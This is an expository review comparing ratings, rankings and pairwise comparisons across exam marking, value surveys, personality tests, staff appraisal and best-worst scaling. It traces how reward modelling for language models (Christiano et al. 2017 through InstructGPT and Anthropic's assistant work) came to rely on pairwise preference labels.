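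The choice of judges can also change what the scores measure. When McMahon and Jones had students and teachers compare work on a chemistry experiment, the reliability was 0.89 for the students and 0.87 for the teachers. But the students prioritized recalling facts, while the teachers prioritized scientific explanation. The reliability figures alone would be no reason to prefer the teachers' scores.

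Jones and Inglis (2023) replied in a blog post, *The validity of comparative judgement*, because the journal does not publish responses to its articles. They agree that expert consensus alone would be a weak basis for changing exams, but deny having relied on it and list the checks their group has run. Comparative judgement scores correlated positively, and often highly, with marks for the same mathematics and science work. Correlations with established tests of mathematical understanding were generally modest, though Jones and Inglis note that those tests often performed poorly themselves.

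They also tested whether the judges' expertise matters. Postgraduates who had not studied mathematics since they were 16 judged mathematical work unreliably, and their scores correlated only modestly with those of research mathematicians. Students who judged one another's work fell between the two groups. Similarly, in the geography study, teachers who taught only GCSE classes judged AS-level essays less consistently than those who taught at the higher level.

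Some of the group's checks were less favourable. In primary schools, students' writing skills predicted their mathematics scores, so judges there may have rewarded good writing as well as good mathematics. Writing skills did not predict mathematics scores in secondary schools.

The reply shows that researchers have tested the validity of comparative judgment in many settings. But most of the checks use marks, grades or test scores as the standard, so the reply does not show that comparing is more valid than marking. A strong correlation with marks suggests that the two methods measure much the same thing. To show an advantage, researchers would have to find something that comparing measures better than marking does.

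### What judges notice when they compare

In their comments, the geography judges often used the exam's official terms, such as "knowledge" and "understanding", but several praised the strength or complexity of an essay's argument, which the mark scheme never mentions. If argument matters in geography, the comparisons may have rewarded something that the marks missed.

Without a mark scheme, judges can also be influenced by things that should not count. After one mathematics exam, the judges told Jones and Inglis that originality and formal notation had counted in a script's favour, and that errors and untidy presentation had counted against it. In an earlier study of videos of English speaking tests, Pollitt and Murray found that candidates' personalities, looks and nationalities somewhat influenced the judges.

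In the GCSE data, Benton and Gallacher found that very short essays got low scores, but very long ones did no better than those of average length. The pattern was almost the same for comparisons, for the average of 17 marks and for the principal examiner's marks, so comparing did not make these judges favour long essays more than marking did. They were all experienced markers, however, and untrained judges might behave differently.

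Comparing and marking also overlap in practice. In *How do judges in Comparative Judgement exercises make their judgements?*, Leech and Chambers (2022) found that some judges could compare scripts only by marking them, although they had been told not to. Conversely, Kelly and colleagues cite research in which examiners marking geography papers reconsidered their marks when the total did not fit their overall impression. The thinking behind the two tasks may therefore differ less than the instructions do, which would help explain why real and artificial comparisons gave such similar results.

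### Where each method suits

Jones and Davies recommend comparisons for varied work that judges have to assess as a whole, and consider them unhelpful for anything people can score objectively, such as a spelling test. Comparisons can also put answers to different questions on one scale, which a single rubric can't do. They help researchers who have no test of the quality they want to measure, because a comparative judgement exercise can produce a scale in a few days, while developing a conventional test often takes years. Schools may benefit too if their teachers have no time to learn a complex mark scheme.

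Where examiners already mark reliably, comparing scripts tends to put them in much the same order as marking them. Holmes and colleagues cite correlations between the two methods of 0.91 to 0.95 for whole AS-level biology scripts, but only 0.54 for English literature scripts from the International Baccalaureate. Comparisons had little to improve in biology. One examiner's mark leaves more room for improvement in subjects like literature, but the results for GCSE English suggest that a second marker or several quick ratings could provide that improvement in less time than comparisons.

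Marking also explains the result more clearly. An examiner's notes and the mark scheme can show a student where they lost marks and give them grounds for an appeal. Pollitt proposed sending disputed scripts for more comparisons, but as Kelly and colleagues point out, extra comparisons don't show whether the judges based their choices on the right things. *Judges' views on pairwise comparative judgement and rank ordering* (2022) lists the lack of diagnostic detail as a main disadvantage of both methods, since teachers may want to know what a student did badly as well as where they ranked.

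## Ranking and rating in surveys, personality tests and staff appraisal

Since at least the 1970s, survey researchers have disagreed about whether to ask people to rate or rank values such as honesty. They cannot check an answer with a second judge, as an exam board can, because nobody else can say how much the respondent values honesty. Employers face a similar choice when they assess staff, but the person being assessed is not the judge, and employers can sometimes use sales figures to check who judged well.

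### Faults of rating scales

Most parents approve of honesty, responsibility and good manners in children, so when a survey asks how important each one is, the ratings cluster at the top of the scale. According to *The Measurement of Values for Children*, a report comparing ratings with rankings, this is one of the main problems with rating values. Such ratings don't show which value a parent would put first if two conflicted. Some respondents even give every item the same score, which survey researchers call non-differentiation.

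People also differ in how they use a scale. *Can High-Dimensional Questionnaires Resolve the Ipsativity Issue of Forced-Choice Response Formats?* (Schulte, Holling and Bürkner, 2020) lists several response styles, including acquiescence (a habit of agreeing with statements regardless of their content), a preference for the ends or the middle of the scale, and general leniency or severity. These styles create misleading correlations. If some people rate everything high and others rate everything low, even unrelated items will tend to correlate positively.

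Researchers can subtract each person's average from their ratings, just as they can for strict and lenient examiners. But this turns a row of identical 5s into a row of zeros, so it can't recover preferences that the respondent never expressed. It can also remove real differences between people, since a parent who rates every quality as extremely important may mean it, while an examiner who gives every essay a high mark is probably lenient.

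### Faults of rankings

Rankings prevent ties and eliminate differences in how respondents use a rating scale. They also take more effort, because respondents must compare each item with the others. *The Measurement of Values for Children* cites an estimate by Munson and McIntyre that ranking takes three times as long as rating. Long lists are especially hard to rank by telephone. Jacoby (2011), in *Measuring Value Choices*, argues that internet surveys have removed much of this difficulty, since respondents can pick the most important item on one screen and choose from the remaining items on the next.

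A more basic problem is that each person's scores add up to the same total. Suppose people rank honesty, obedience and curiosity, with 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, so the total is always 6. Suppose also that people's opinions of the three qualities are unrelated, so all six possible orders are equally common.

| Score for honesty | Possible scores for obedience | Average score for obedience |
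|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 or 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 or 3 | 2.5 |

People who rank honesty higher rank obedience lower on average, because they have already given honesty one of the top places. With three items, the correlation between the two ranks is −0.5 even though people's opinions of honesty and obedience are unrelated. With k items it is −1/(k − 1), or about −0.08 for 13 items.

Scores with a constant sum, which psychologists call ipsative, can't show how much a person cares overall. Someone who cares strongly about all three qualities and someone who barely cares about any of them both get 6 points in total. Subtracting each person's average from their ratings creates the same problem, since the adjusted ratings always add up to zero.

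### Parents' values in the 1980 General Social Survey

*The measurement of values in surveys* (Alwin and Krosnick, 1985) compared ranking with rating using data from the 1980 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults. The survey randomly assigned respondents to one of three forms, each covering the same 13 qualities that a child might have. On two forms, respondents picked the three most desirable qualities and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of those. These two forms differed only in whether they referred to the child as "he" or "a child". The third form asked respondents to rate each quality on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important".

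*The Measurement of Values for Children* gives detailed results from this experiment for 973 parents. As a group, the parents put the qualities in almost the same order whichever method they used, and the two orders had a correlation of 0.966. Honesty came first and "acting like a child should" came last in both. A researcher who only wanted to know what American parents valued most could have used either method.

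The rankings suggested that parents who valued self-direction (such as good judgment and curiosity) cared less about conformity (such as obedience and good manners), but the ratings suggested that they tended to value both. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying attitudes that could explain the correlations among many answers. The rankings fitted a single dimension, with self-direction at one end and conformity at the other. The ratings needed two dimensions, one for each, and these had a positive correlation of 0.68.

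Rating and ranking each have a known fault that could have produced the results. The researchers suspected that some parents had rated everything highly, which would make all 13 ratings correlate positively, as they did. Parents can't rank both groups of qualities at the top, so the ranking task itself creates some of the opposition between the groups. The researchers' statistical model allowed for the fact that each parent's ranks add up to the same total, but it fitted the rankings poorly.

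To test validity, they checked how well parents' education, occupational prestige, income, race and religion predicted each measure of self-direction versus conformity. For the ratings, this measure was the difference between the two dimensions. The parents' characteristics explained 44% of the variance in the ranking measure and 27% in the rating measure. This favours rankings, but the test may have been biased towards them, because the researchers chose predictors that had worked in earlier studies of these values, all of which had used rankings.

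### What equal ratings mean

In *A Test of the Form-Resistant Correlation Hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) examined whether ratings and rankings gave different results because some respondents rated everything equally to avoid difficult choices. They used data from 466 adults in the same survey. When they removed the respondents who barely distinguished between qualities, the ratings gave results similar to those usually found with rankings. They concluded that ranking may be the better way to measure values.

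That conclusion holds only if respondents give equal ratings to avoid choosing. A respondent who sincerely values several qualities equally would give the same ratings, and a ranking would force that person to invent an order.

Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996), in *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, had the same people both rank and rate 42 values, give their attitudes to 30 controversial issues, and judge how acceptable 74 behaviours were. The researchers identified 18 pairs of a value and a related attitude in advance, and matched the value of honesty with judgments of 18 dishonest behaviours. They then compared how strongly the ratings and the rankings correlated with these 36 attitudes and judgments.

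Ratings were more valid than rankings overall. The researchers also divided participants into three groups by how much their ratings differed from value to value. Ratings tended to be more valid than rankings in both the low and middle groups. If equal ratings were mostly evasive, rankings should have helped most in the low group. The result suggests that many ties were sincere, and that forcing people to break them added noise.

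This test may also be flawed. If participants reported their attitudes on rating scales, their individual habits in using scales could have raised the correlations between those attitudes and the value ratings. Schulte and colleagues identify the same bias in studies of personality tests.

Ranking and rating may also differ less than the dispute over them implies. In *Two of a kind*, Moors, Vriens and colleagues asked the same respondents both ranking and rating questions about what they valued in a job. A large share showed a similar pattern of preferences in both.

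### Comparing values in twos and threes

A single ranking doesn't show whether a respondent would give the same order again. Jacoby examined this with the method of triads, in which respondents see three items at a time and pick the most and least important. A nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults judged freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. Five values form ten triads, and each pair appears in three of them, so every respondent compared every pair three times.

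Of the 812 people who completed all ten triads, 83.5% made the same choice all three times for at least five of the ten pairs, but nobody did so for all ten. Somebody answering at random would do so for 2.5 pairs on average. When Jacoby took each respondent's majority choice for each pair, about 70% of respondents had choices that fitted a single order. In an earlier survey with similar values, the figure was almost 88%. Most people therefore seem to have priorities among these values, but asking them to compare the values does not remove inconsistency.

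After the 2006 midterm election, 652 people ranked the same five values directly. The typical person's ranking correlated at 0.70 with the order implied by their earlier choices, although for 12% the correlation was negative. The repeated comparisons in the ten triads had shown how consistent people were, but the single ranking predicted political views at least as well. It explained 34.5% of the variance in party identification, compared with 22.6% for the triads, and 35.9% of the variance in ideology, compared with 33.4%.

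*Checking for Systematic Value Preferences Using the Method of Triads* found that choices among five political values, presented three at a time, explained more of the variation in ideology, party identification, presidential approval and voting than ratings did. These outcomes often involve trade-offs between values, so a measure of people's priorities may explain them better than a measure of how much people approve of each value.

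*Scaled Paired Comparisons as an Alternative to Ratings and Rankings* (2025) also supports comparisons. The researchers studied values connected with liberal democracy and compared their method with rating questions modelled on those in the European Social Survey. The comparisons took respondents longer but had higher reliability and construct validity, meaning that the results related to other measures more as theory predicts. The researchers left out some comparisons to keep the number of questions manageable. In a scaled comparison, people typically indicate how strongly they prefer an item as well as which one they prefer, so the result doesn't show that recording only the preferred item would have worked as well. The researchers describe the study as exploratory and recommend the method especially for items so popular that people would rate them all highly.

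### Forced-choice personality tests

Job applicants also have a reason to fake their answers on personality tests. On a rating scale, an applicant can strongly agree with "I finish what I start". A forced-choice test makes the applicant choose between statements that sound equally attractive, such as "I finish what I start" and "I enjoy meeting people". Schulte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis showing that this format greatly reduces faking. Ratings are still by far the most popular way to measure personality, according to Bürkner's *On the Information Obtainable from Comparative Judgments* (2022).

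The traditional way to score a forced-choice test is to give a trait a point each time the person picks one of its statements. Everyone's scores therefore add up to the same total. An employer can see that an applicant is more conscientious than sociable, but can't tell whether the applicant is more conscientious than the other candidates.

A newer approach, the Thurstonian item response theory model, tries to recover absolute levels. It treats a statement's appeal to a person as depending on the person's traits, plus noise. The probability of choosing statement 1 over statement 2 is

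Φ((m + λ₁t₁ − λ₂t₂) / √(ψ₁² + ψ₂²))

Here t₁ and t₂ are the person's levels on the two traits, λ₁ and λ₂ measure how strongly each statement reflects its trait, ψ₁² and ψ₂² are the noise variances, and m is the difference in the two statements' average appeal. As in the original Thurstone model, the person chooses the statement that makes the stronger impression. When a test uses blocks of three statements, the model treats each block as three comparisons. The inventory in *Development of a Forced-Choice Personality Inventory via Thurstonian Item Response Theory (TIRT)* has 25 such blocks, which give 75 comparisons.

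Whether the model can recover absolute levels depends heavily on the wording of the statements. For example, one applicant might be one standard deviation above average in both conscientiousness and sociability, and another one standard deviation below average in both. In this example, m is 0, each noise variance is 0.51, and λ is 0.7 for a statement that indicates a high level of its trait and −0.7 for one that indicates a low level. The table shows how likely each applicant is to choose "I finish what I start".

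| Alternative statement | Applicant high on both traits | Applicant low on both traits |
|---|---|---|
| "I enjoy meeting people" | 50% | 50% |
| "I avoid meeting people" | 92% | 8% |

With the first pair, the two traits cancel out and both applicants have the same chance. The second pair separates the applicants because λ₂ is negative, so the two traits add together. Combining pairs of both kinds lets the model estimate each trait's absolute level. But an applicant can easily see that "I avoid meeting people" is the less flattering answer, so the pairs that give the most information about absolute levels are also the easiest to fake.

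Schulte and colleagues used simulations to test whether measuring many traits would solve the problem without such pairs. The model performed well under ideal conditions, but its scores were not reliable enough under most realistic conditions. The scores also remained partly ipsative even with 30 traits, far more than most personality tests measure.

Evidence from real test-takers is mixed. Schulte and colleagues list three studies in which forced-choice scores from the newer model were as valid as ratings or somewhat less so, and one in which the forced-choice scores predicted school grades slightly better. In another study, scores from the newer model did not predict job performance, while traditional scores from the same questionnaire correlated with it at 0.38. In most studies that compared the format with ratings, test-takers had little reason to fake and the researchers checked validity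 against other rating scales, both of which favoured ratings. In the one study where more was at stake and the criterion was a forced-choice measure, forced choice did better than ordinary ratings, but ratings did equally well after the researchers adjusted them for response bias.

Test-takers don't necessarily find choosing easier, either. When researchers have asked directly, people have said it is harder to express their real attitudes by choosing than by rating. In one study with blocks of three statements, however, 76% reported no difficulty keeping them in mind.

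### Comparing employees

Supervisors disagree about staff roughly as much as examiners disagree about essays. The meta-analysis *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings* found an average inter-rater reliability of 0.52 for supervisors' overall ratings. Inter-rater reliability was always lower than intra-rater reliability, so a supervisor can be fairly consistent and still disagree with colleagues. Supervisors could disagree partly because some rate more severely than others, or because they see different parts of an employee's work.

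According to *When Rating Format Induces Different Rating*, Landy and Farr reviewed a large body of research in 1980 and found no clear evidence that any rating format was best. They called for a moratorium on studies of rating formats, and most researchers observed it for the next 30 years.

Later evidence gave comparisons more support. Heneman's 1986 meta-analysis of 23 studies found that supervisors' judgments matched measures of employees' results, such as sales, more closely when supervisors compared employees with one another than when they rated each against a fixed standard. Such measures are more independent of the rating method than the criteria in most values studies. But the meta-analysis compared the formats across studies that may also have differed in their jobs and supervisors, and format did not explain all the variation between the studies.

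Wagner and Goffin (1997), in *Differences in Accuracy of Absolute and Comparative Performance-Appraisal Methods*, had 80 people watch videos of four lecturers and judge them a day later using both methods, then measured four kinds of accuracy. Comparative ratings more accurately showed which lecturer was strong in which respect, and which aspects of lecturing were strong or weak across the group. They had no reported advantage in estimating the group's overall level or in separating the better lecturers from the worse ones overall. This last result matters for pairwise labels, which usually record only which item is better overall. Absolute ratings were not more accurate on any of the four measures.

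*Taking Advantage of Social Comparisons in Performance Appraisal* (Goffin, Johnston and colleagues, 2009) tested the relative percentile method on 170 managers. In this method, a rater scores each employee from 0 to 100 relative to other employees, with 50 as average. The managers also took part in an assessment centre, a set of exercises that employers use to evaluate staff. The percentile judgments helped predict the assessment centre results even after the researchers accounted for ordinary ratings.

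*Is It All Relative?* reviews research on workplace, social and personality judgments and concludes that comparative ratings are often more valid than absolute ones. Employers may still have reasons to avoid them. An employee can improve and still fall in a ranking because colleagues improved more. In two studies with 208 and 393 participants, *Absolute vs Relative Performance Rating Formats* found that people considered absolute formats fairer.

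### Best-worst scaling

Best-worst scaling extends the method of triads to larger groups, usually of four items. A judge picks the best and worst item in each group. If A is best and D is worst, A ranks above B, C and D, and B and C rank above D. These two choices give the order of five of the six possible pairs, all except B and C. An item's score is usually the share of its appearances in which judges called it best minus the share in which they called it worst.

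Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared best-worst scaling with rating on 3,207 English words and short phrases. Online workers judged how positive or negative each one was. In the rating version, 20 workers scored each term from −4 to 4. In the best-worst version, each term appeared in eight groups of four, and ten workers judged each group. Both versions used about 64,000 answers, counting each best-worst judgment as one.

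Split-halves reliability was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with only 30% as many answers. The gap was largest for positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", with 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

Both versions collected the same number of answers, but a rating covers one term and a best-worst answer covers four. Each half of the data therefore contained 10 views of every term in the rating version and 40 in the best-worst version. The Spearman-Brown formula gives a rough estimate of how reliable the ratings would have been with 40 views of each term.

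| Terms | Ratings, 10 views | Ratings, estimate for 40 views | Best-worst scaling, 40 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Negative phrases with a negation | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Positive phrases with a word like "might" | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Positive phrases with a negation | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The extra views could account for the whole advantage across all terms, but not for the advantage on positive phrases with a negation, perhaps because a phrase like "nothing wrong" is harder to place on a scale by itself than beside "wonderful" and "terrible". There were only 83 such phrases, so this explanation needs more evidence.

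Whether best-worst scaling saves effort depends on how long judges take to consider four items. To reach a reliability of 0.95, judges had to see each term about 12 times, compared with 10 for ratings, but each best-worst answer covers four terms. The saving would disappear if an answer took more than about 3.3 times as long as a rating. Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure mental effort. People can read four short phrases almost at a glance, but reading would take up most of the time with four long chatbot answers.

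The study also measured intra-rater agreement by having the same workers rate 180 terms a second time. They changed their score in 37% of cases, by an average of 1.27 points, and changes became more common as the time between the two ratings increased. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) suggests that such changes may occur because annotators adjust their interpretation of a scale as they see more examples. But Kiritchenko and Mohammad give no matching figure for repeated best-worst choices, so the 37% doesn't show that those choices are more stable.

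### Judging oneself and judging something else

The more reliable method is not always the more valid one. *The Measurement of Values for Children* summarises earlier research in which rankings were slightly more stable over time, but ratings were somewhat better predictors. The evidence for best-worst scaling concerns reliability, so by itself it can't show which method better measures what people think.

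The better format for measuring people's own attitudes depends on whether the researcher wants to know their priorities or how strongly they feel. Comparisons are suited to asking which of two values a voter would sacrifice, but they are a poor way to find out whether someone is anxious or satisfied, because they don't measure the overall level of a feeling.

When people judge something other than themselves, such as an employee's work, a general tendency to give high scores is usually error, and comparisons remove it. The evidence that comparisons are valid is also stronger here, since some studies checked the judgments against actual results. Labelling chatbot answers resembles this kind of judgment when an answer can be right or wrong. When a request has many good answers, a labeller's choice partly reflects personal taste, and the conflicting evidence from the values studies becomes more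 relevant.

Even the research on staff appraisal gives only partial support to pairwise labels. In the relative percentile method, raters compare employees but score them on a 100-point scale, so an employer can still see whether one employee is slightly or far better than another. The method's success supports giving raters a reference point, but does not show whether recording only the winner would work as well.

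## Why reward modelling adopted pairwise labels

Reward models grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but somebody has to invent one for a robot that should tidy a table, and a badly chosen reward can teach the robot the wrong behaviour. Researchers therefore began asking people to judge the program's behaviour instead. Their papers explain why they usually asked for comparisons, although much of the early work weighed comparisons against something other than ratings.

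### Preference learning before 2017

One early use was in computer graphics. An artist who wants a surface to look metallic may have to adjust sliders with names like "Fresnel reflectance coefficient" until the picture looks right. In *Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (2007), Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh described a tool that shows the artist two images, lets them pick the one closer to what they want, and uses the Thurstone model to choose which settings to try next. They argued that numerical scales often have problems with validity and reliability, that a user's scale can drift over time, and that comparisons give more robust results for less mental effort.

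Brochu, Cora and de Freitas (2010) repeated this argument in *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions*. They added that rating scales vary from user to user, and that early examples can dominate a user's scale, which they called anchoring. Scales also vary in exam marking, where examiners differ in severity, while drift and anchoring resemble the sequence effects in experiments on tones. Differences between users hardly matter for a tool that learns one artist's taste in one session, but drift and anchoring could.

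For drift and anchoring, the tutorial cites a statistics textbook by Siegel and Castellan and a book on decision-making by Payne and colleagues. For the benefits of comparing, it cites Kingsley and Kendall, whose book is on rank correlation. It also mentions prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people value outcomes relative to a reference point. Most of these are general works rather than direct tests of the two formats, and Brochu and colleagues report no measurements from them.

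In a companion paper, *A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design*, Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas (2010) were more cautious. They agreed that choosing between two items avoids some problems of rating but noted that it also has drawbacks. Users of the earlier tool had found pairs inefficient and wanted to pick from a larger gallery, so the new tool showed four animations of smoke at once.

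In robotics, the usual alternative to writing a reward was for an expert to demonstrate the task. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag worked on swarms of robots, where an expert can judge what the swarm does but can hardly show each robot how to behave. In *Preference-Based Policy Learning* (2011), the robot demonstrated and the expert ranked its attempts. Their later paper, *APRIL* (2012), improved the choice of which attempt to show the expert next. The program describes each attempt by the share of time the robot spends in various states, such as one combination of sensor readings and movements. It then searches for state weights that score the preferred attempt above the rejected one. A couple of dozen comparisons were enough to solve two simulated problems, driving a car up a hill and planning cancer treatment.

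Akrour and colleagues described preference learning as "allegedly less demanding for the expert" than learning from demonstrations. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) later listed an expert's possible tasks from hardest to easiest: assigning a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the robot's attempt, and ranking two attempts. The list did not include rating an attempt, so it gives no reason to prefer comparisons to ratings.

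Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had the same motive in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (2012). They proposed showing an expert two short clips of behaviour that start from the same situation and asking which is closer to the target behaviour. They expected short clips to be easy to judge, but the expert in their experiments was a program that already knew the target, so the results provide no evidence about people.

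Some researchers objected to numerical rewards because the numbers can be arbitrary. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, give the example of a program that plans cancer treatment. Its designer wants to put avoiding a patient's death above every other goal, but an infinite penalty breaks standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick a finite number. Comparisons remove the need to pick one. This argument is aimed at rewards that a programmer fixes in advance for each event, and it is much weaker against asking a doctor to score whole treatment plans from 1 to 10.

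### The same psychology as an argument for ratings

A few machine learning researchers cited psychology more directly. In slides for the talk *Statistical Learning and Optimization Based on Comparative Judgments*, Nowak (2013) stated that people are much more reliable at comparing than at giving numerical ratings. One of the two papers he cited, by Bijmolt and Wedel, is about ways to collect similarity judgments. The other, the paper by Stewart, Brown and Chater on naming tones by number, presents a theory that doesn't imply that comparisons are more precise.

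In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used psychology to argue for ratings. They accepted that people are better at relative judgments, but pointed out that a comparison supplies only one bit of information, less than any of the limits in Miller's review. They therefore had an expert give numerical scores to a robot's attempts to grasp objects. Earlier studies had shown that such scores are noisy, so their reward model estimated the noise, and the expert gave another score only when the model was uncertain enough.

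Miller's figures come from tasks like naming tones, so they don't measure how much information a score for a robot's grasp conveys. But Daniel and colleagues had identified the trade-off between noise and information that determines which format is better.

El Asri, Piot and colleagues, in *Score-based inverse reinforcement learning*, developed a method that learns a reward from scores for whole sequences of behaviour. Ratings also had a practical advantage, because an expert could score the logs of a system already in use without producing new behaviour or pairing up old examples. By 2017, researchers had working methods for learning from both ratings and comparisons.

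### Teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), a paper from OpenAI and DeepMind, brought comparisons into modern reward modelling. Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained programs to control simulated robots and play Atari games without access to the true reward. They wanted a method that works when people can recognise good behaviour but not demonstrate it, needs no expert knowledge, and uses little human time.

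Contractors read one or two sentences about a task and then watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long. They could prefer either clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers left the pair out. A neural network learned to assign a reward to every moment of a clip, and the Bradley-Terry model used the total reward of each clip to predict which one the contractor would prefer. The researchers then trained the program to maximize this predicted reward and used clips of its new behaviour for further comparisons.

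Christiano and colleagues also changed the Bradley-Terry model to allow for careless answers. The original model predicts almost no mistakes when one item is far better than the other. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so people would get even the most obvious comparison wrong 5% of the time.

With 700 human comparisons per task, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the results ranged from beating ordinary training in one racing game to failing to pass the first level of another game. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, although nobody had written a reward for them. It learned from 900 comparisons, which the researchers made themselves in less than an hour.

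Each comparison took three to five seconds on average. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels would take about five hours and cost about $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. People's time was therefore no longer the main obstacle. The researchers don't report how long it takes to score a single clip, which requires watching only half as much video.

### The reason Christiano and colleagues gave

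Christiano and colleagues say they chose comparisons mainly because, in their experience, people could compare clips consistently far more easily than they could score them consistently, particularly with the simulated robots and with new behaviours like the backflip. They give no figures to show that comparisons are more reliable per judgment, and they don't describe the rating scale they tried, how many people used it or how they judged consistency.

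The claim is plausible for these tasks. The robot improves throughout training, so the range of behaviour keeps changing. A rater who gives the first recognisable hop an 8 out of 10 has little room left for a good jump an hour later, and might start scoring hops lower. This drift would make early scores inconsistent with later ones. It is also hard to say what a 6 out of 10 would mean for one second of a backflip. Comparing two clips from the same stage of training avoids both problems.

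Rating chatbot answers differs from rating these clips in both respects. Labellers have probably already read many good and bad pieces of writing, and developers can describe each point on the scale. An informal finding about short videos of robots therefore isn't strong evidence about ratings of text.

The results give some idea of how noisy the comparisons were. Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with labels from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. In the robot tasks, human comparisons were between half as efficient as the program's and equally efficient, except in one task where they did better. On most Atari games, human comparisons were often about as useful as 40% fewer comparisons from the program. The researchers suggest that labelling errors, disagreement between contractors and the uneven pace of labelling could explain the difference.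 To show that comparisons are more consistent than ratings, they would have needed to measure human scores in the same way.

Their citations don't fill this gap. For the formula that links rewards to choices, they cite Bradley and Terry, the psychologists Luce and Shepard, and Elo, who devised the rating system used in chess. These works explain how to turn choices into a scale. Elo's system isn't evidence that people compare better than they rate, because a chess game has a winner whether or not anybody judges it. The reference list includes no psychometric study of ratings against comparisons. It omits Thurstone, as well as Shah and colleagues, whose experiments on that question had already appeared.

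Christiano and colleagues cite the 2010 animation paper by Brochu and colleagues, which provides an indirect link to psychology because it cites Payne and colleagues on drift and anchoring. But Christiano and colleagues cite the animation paper only as an example of using preferences outside reinforcement learning. They also cite Daniel and colleagues for the idea of asking about cases where the reward model is uncertain, without discussing that paper's argument for ratings.

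### A test with perfect scores

Christiano and colleagues tested how label format affects training. In one version, a program supplied the true total reward for each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. In the other, the program identified only the preferred clip in each pair. They used 700 labels per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game. Comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. On Atari, the two formats often gave very different results, but neither was consistently better.

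The robot result is surprising because the true totals contain all the information in the comparisons and more. The explanation must lie in how the reward model learned from the numbers, since no people took part who might have found comparisons easier.

Christiano and colleagues suggest that the scale of the rewards was the problem. They trained the model on scores by minimising squared error, which penalises large misses heavily. Suppose four clips have true total rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 100. The table shows two possible sets of predictions, with the total squared error and the total Bradley-Terry penalty across all six comparisons.

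| Predictions for clips worth 1, 2, 3 and 100 | Squared error | Bradley-Terry penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 and 80 | 400 | 0.75 |
| 3, 2, 1 and 100 | 8 | 4.75 |

The first set of predictions puts all four clips in the right order, but its squared error is 50 times that of the second set because it underestimates the best clip. The second set reverses the order of the three weaker clips. A robot at an early stage of training produces mostly weak clips, so a reward model that reverses their order would train it to get worse. The comparison penalty is lower for the first set, because it barely changes whether the best clip is predicted to win by 77 or by 97.

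Human ratings rarely cause this problem. On a scale from 1 to 7, no error can exceed 6 points, so a single item can't dominate training in the same way. On Atari, where the researchers had limited the rewards so that the model in effect predicted only whether they were positive or negative, comparisons no longer had a consistent advantage. The researchers considered such limits unsuitable for the robot tasks because the relative size of the rewards matters there. The test therefore shows that comparisons work well for rewards of very different sizes, but not that they beat a bounded rating scale, and it can't support the claim about human consistency.

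Error-free comparisons also gave more information in these experiments than they do for chatbots. They normally show only the order of the items, not the distances between them. Here, though, the model added up the rewards within each clip, and the order of the sums limits what the distances can be. If an error-free judge prefers a clip with two walking moments to a clip with one standing moment and one running moment, the reward for walking must be higher than the average of the rewards for standing and running. A typical chatbot reward model gives one score to a whole answer, so its labels don't provide this information.

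### From video clips to text

Several of the same people, including Christiano, applied the method to language models in Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, which trained models to continue stories and summarise articles. They again gave consistency as their reason for using comparisons. In early trials, people had struggled to give consistent, finely graded scores, and tests on artificial tasks had suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. As in 2017, they gave no figures for the human trials. In 2018, Kreutzer and colleagues had published a direct test of the two formats on machine translations.

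Text also takes longer to label. A person can watch two short clips in a few seconds, but has to read an article before judging a summary of it. Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to pick the best of four texts, to get more information from the time spent reading each prompt. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) went back to two summaries at a time in *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*. Their main changes to the labelling were meant to improve its quality, and they worked much more closely with the labellers to make sure they agreed on what a good summary was.

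OpenAI used longer rankings for InstructGPT, the model that preceded ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, asked labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each prompt in order to collect comparisons faster. Nine answers form 36 pairs, but these are not independent, since a labeller who misreads one answer can get up to eight pairs wrong. The labellers also rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 7, but OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings.

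At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold conversations with a model and choose the better of two replies at each turn. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mainly discusses which qualities the workers should judge, such as helpfulness, and the workers were left to interpret these terms themselves. By then, comparing answers was an established method that needed little defence. Dario Amodei and Tom Brown worked on both this paper and the 2017 one.

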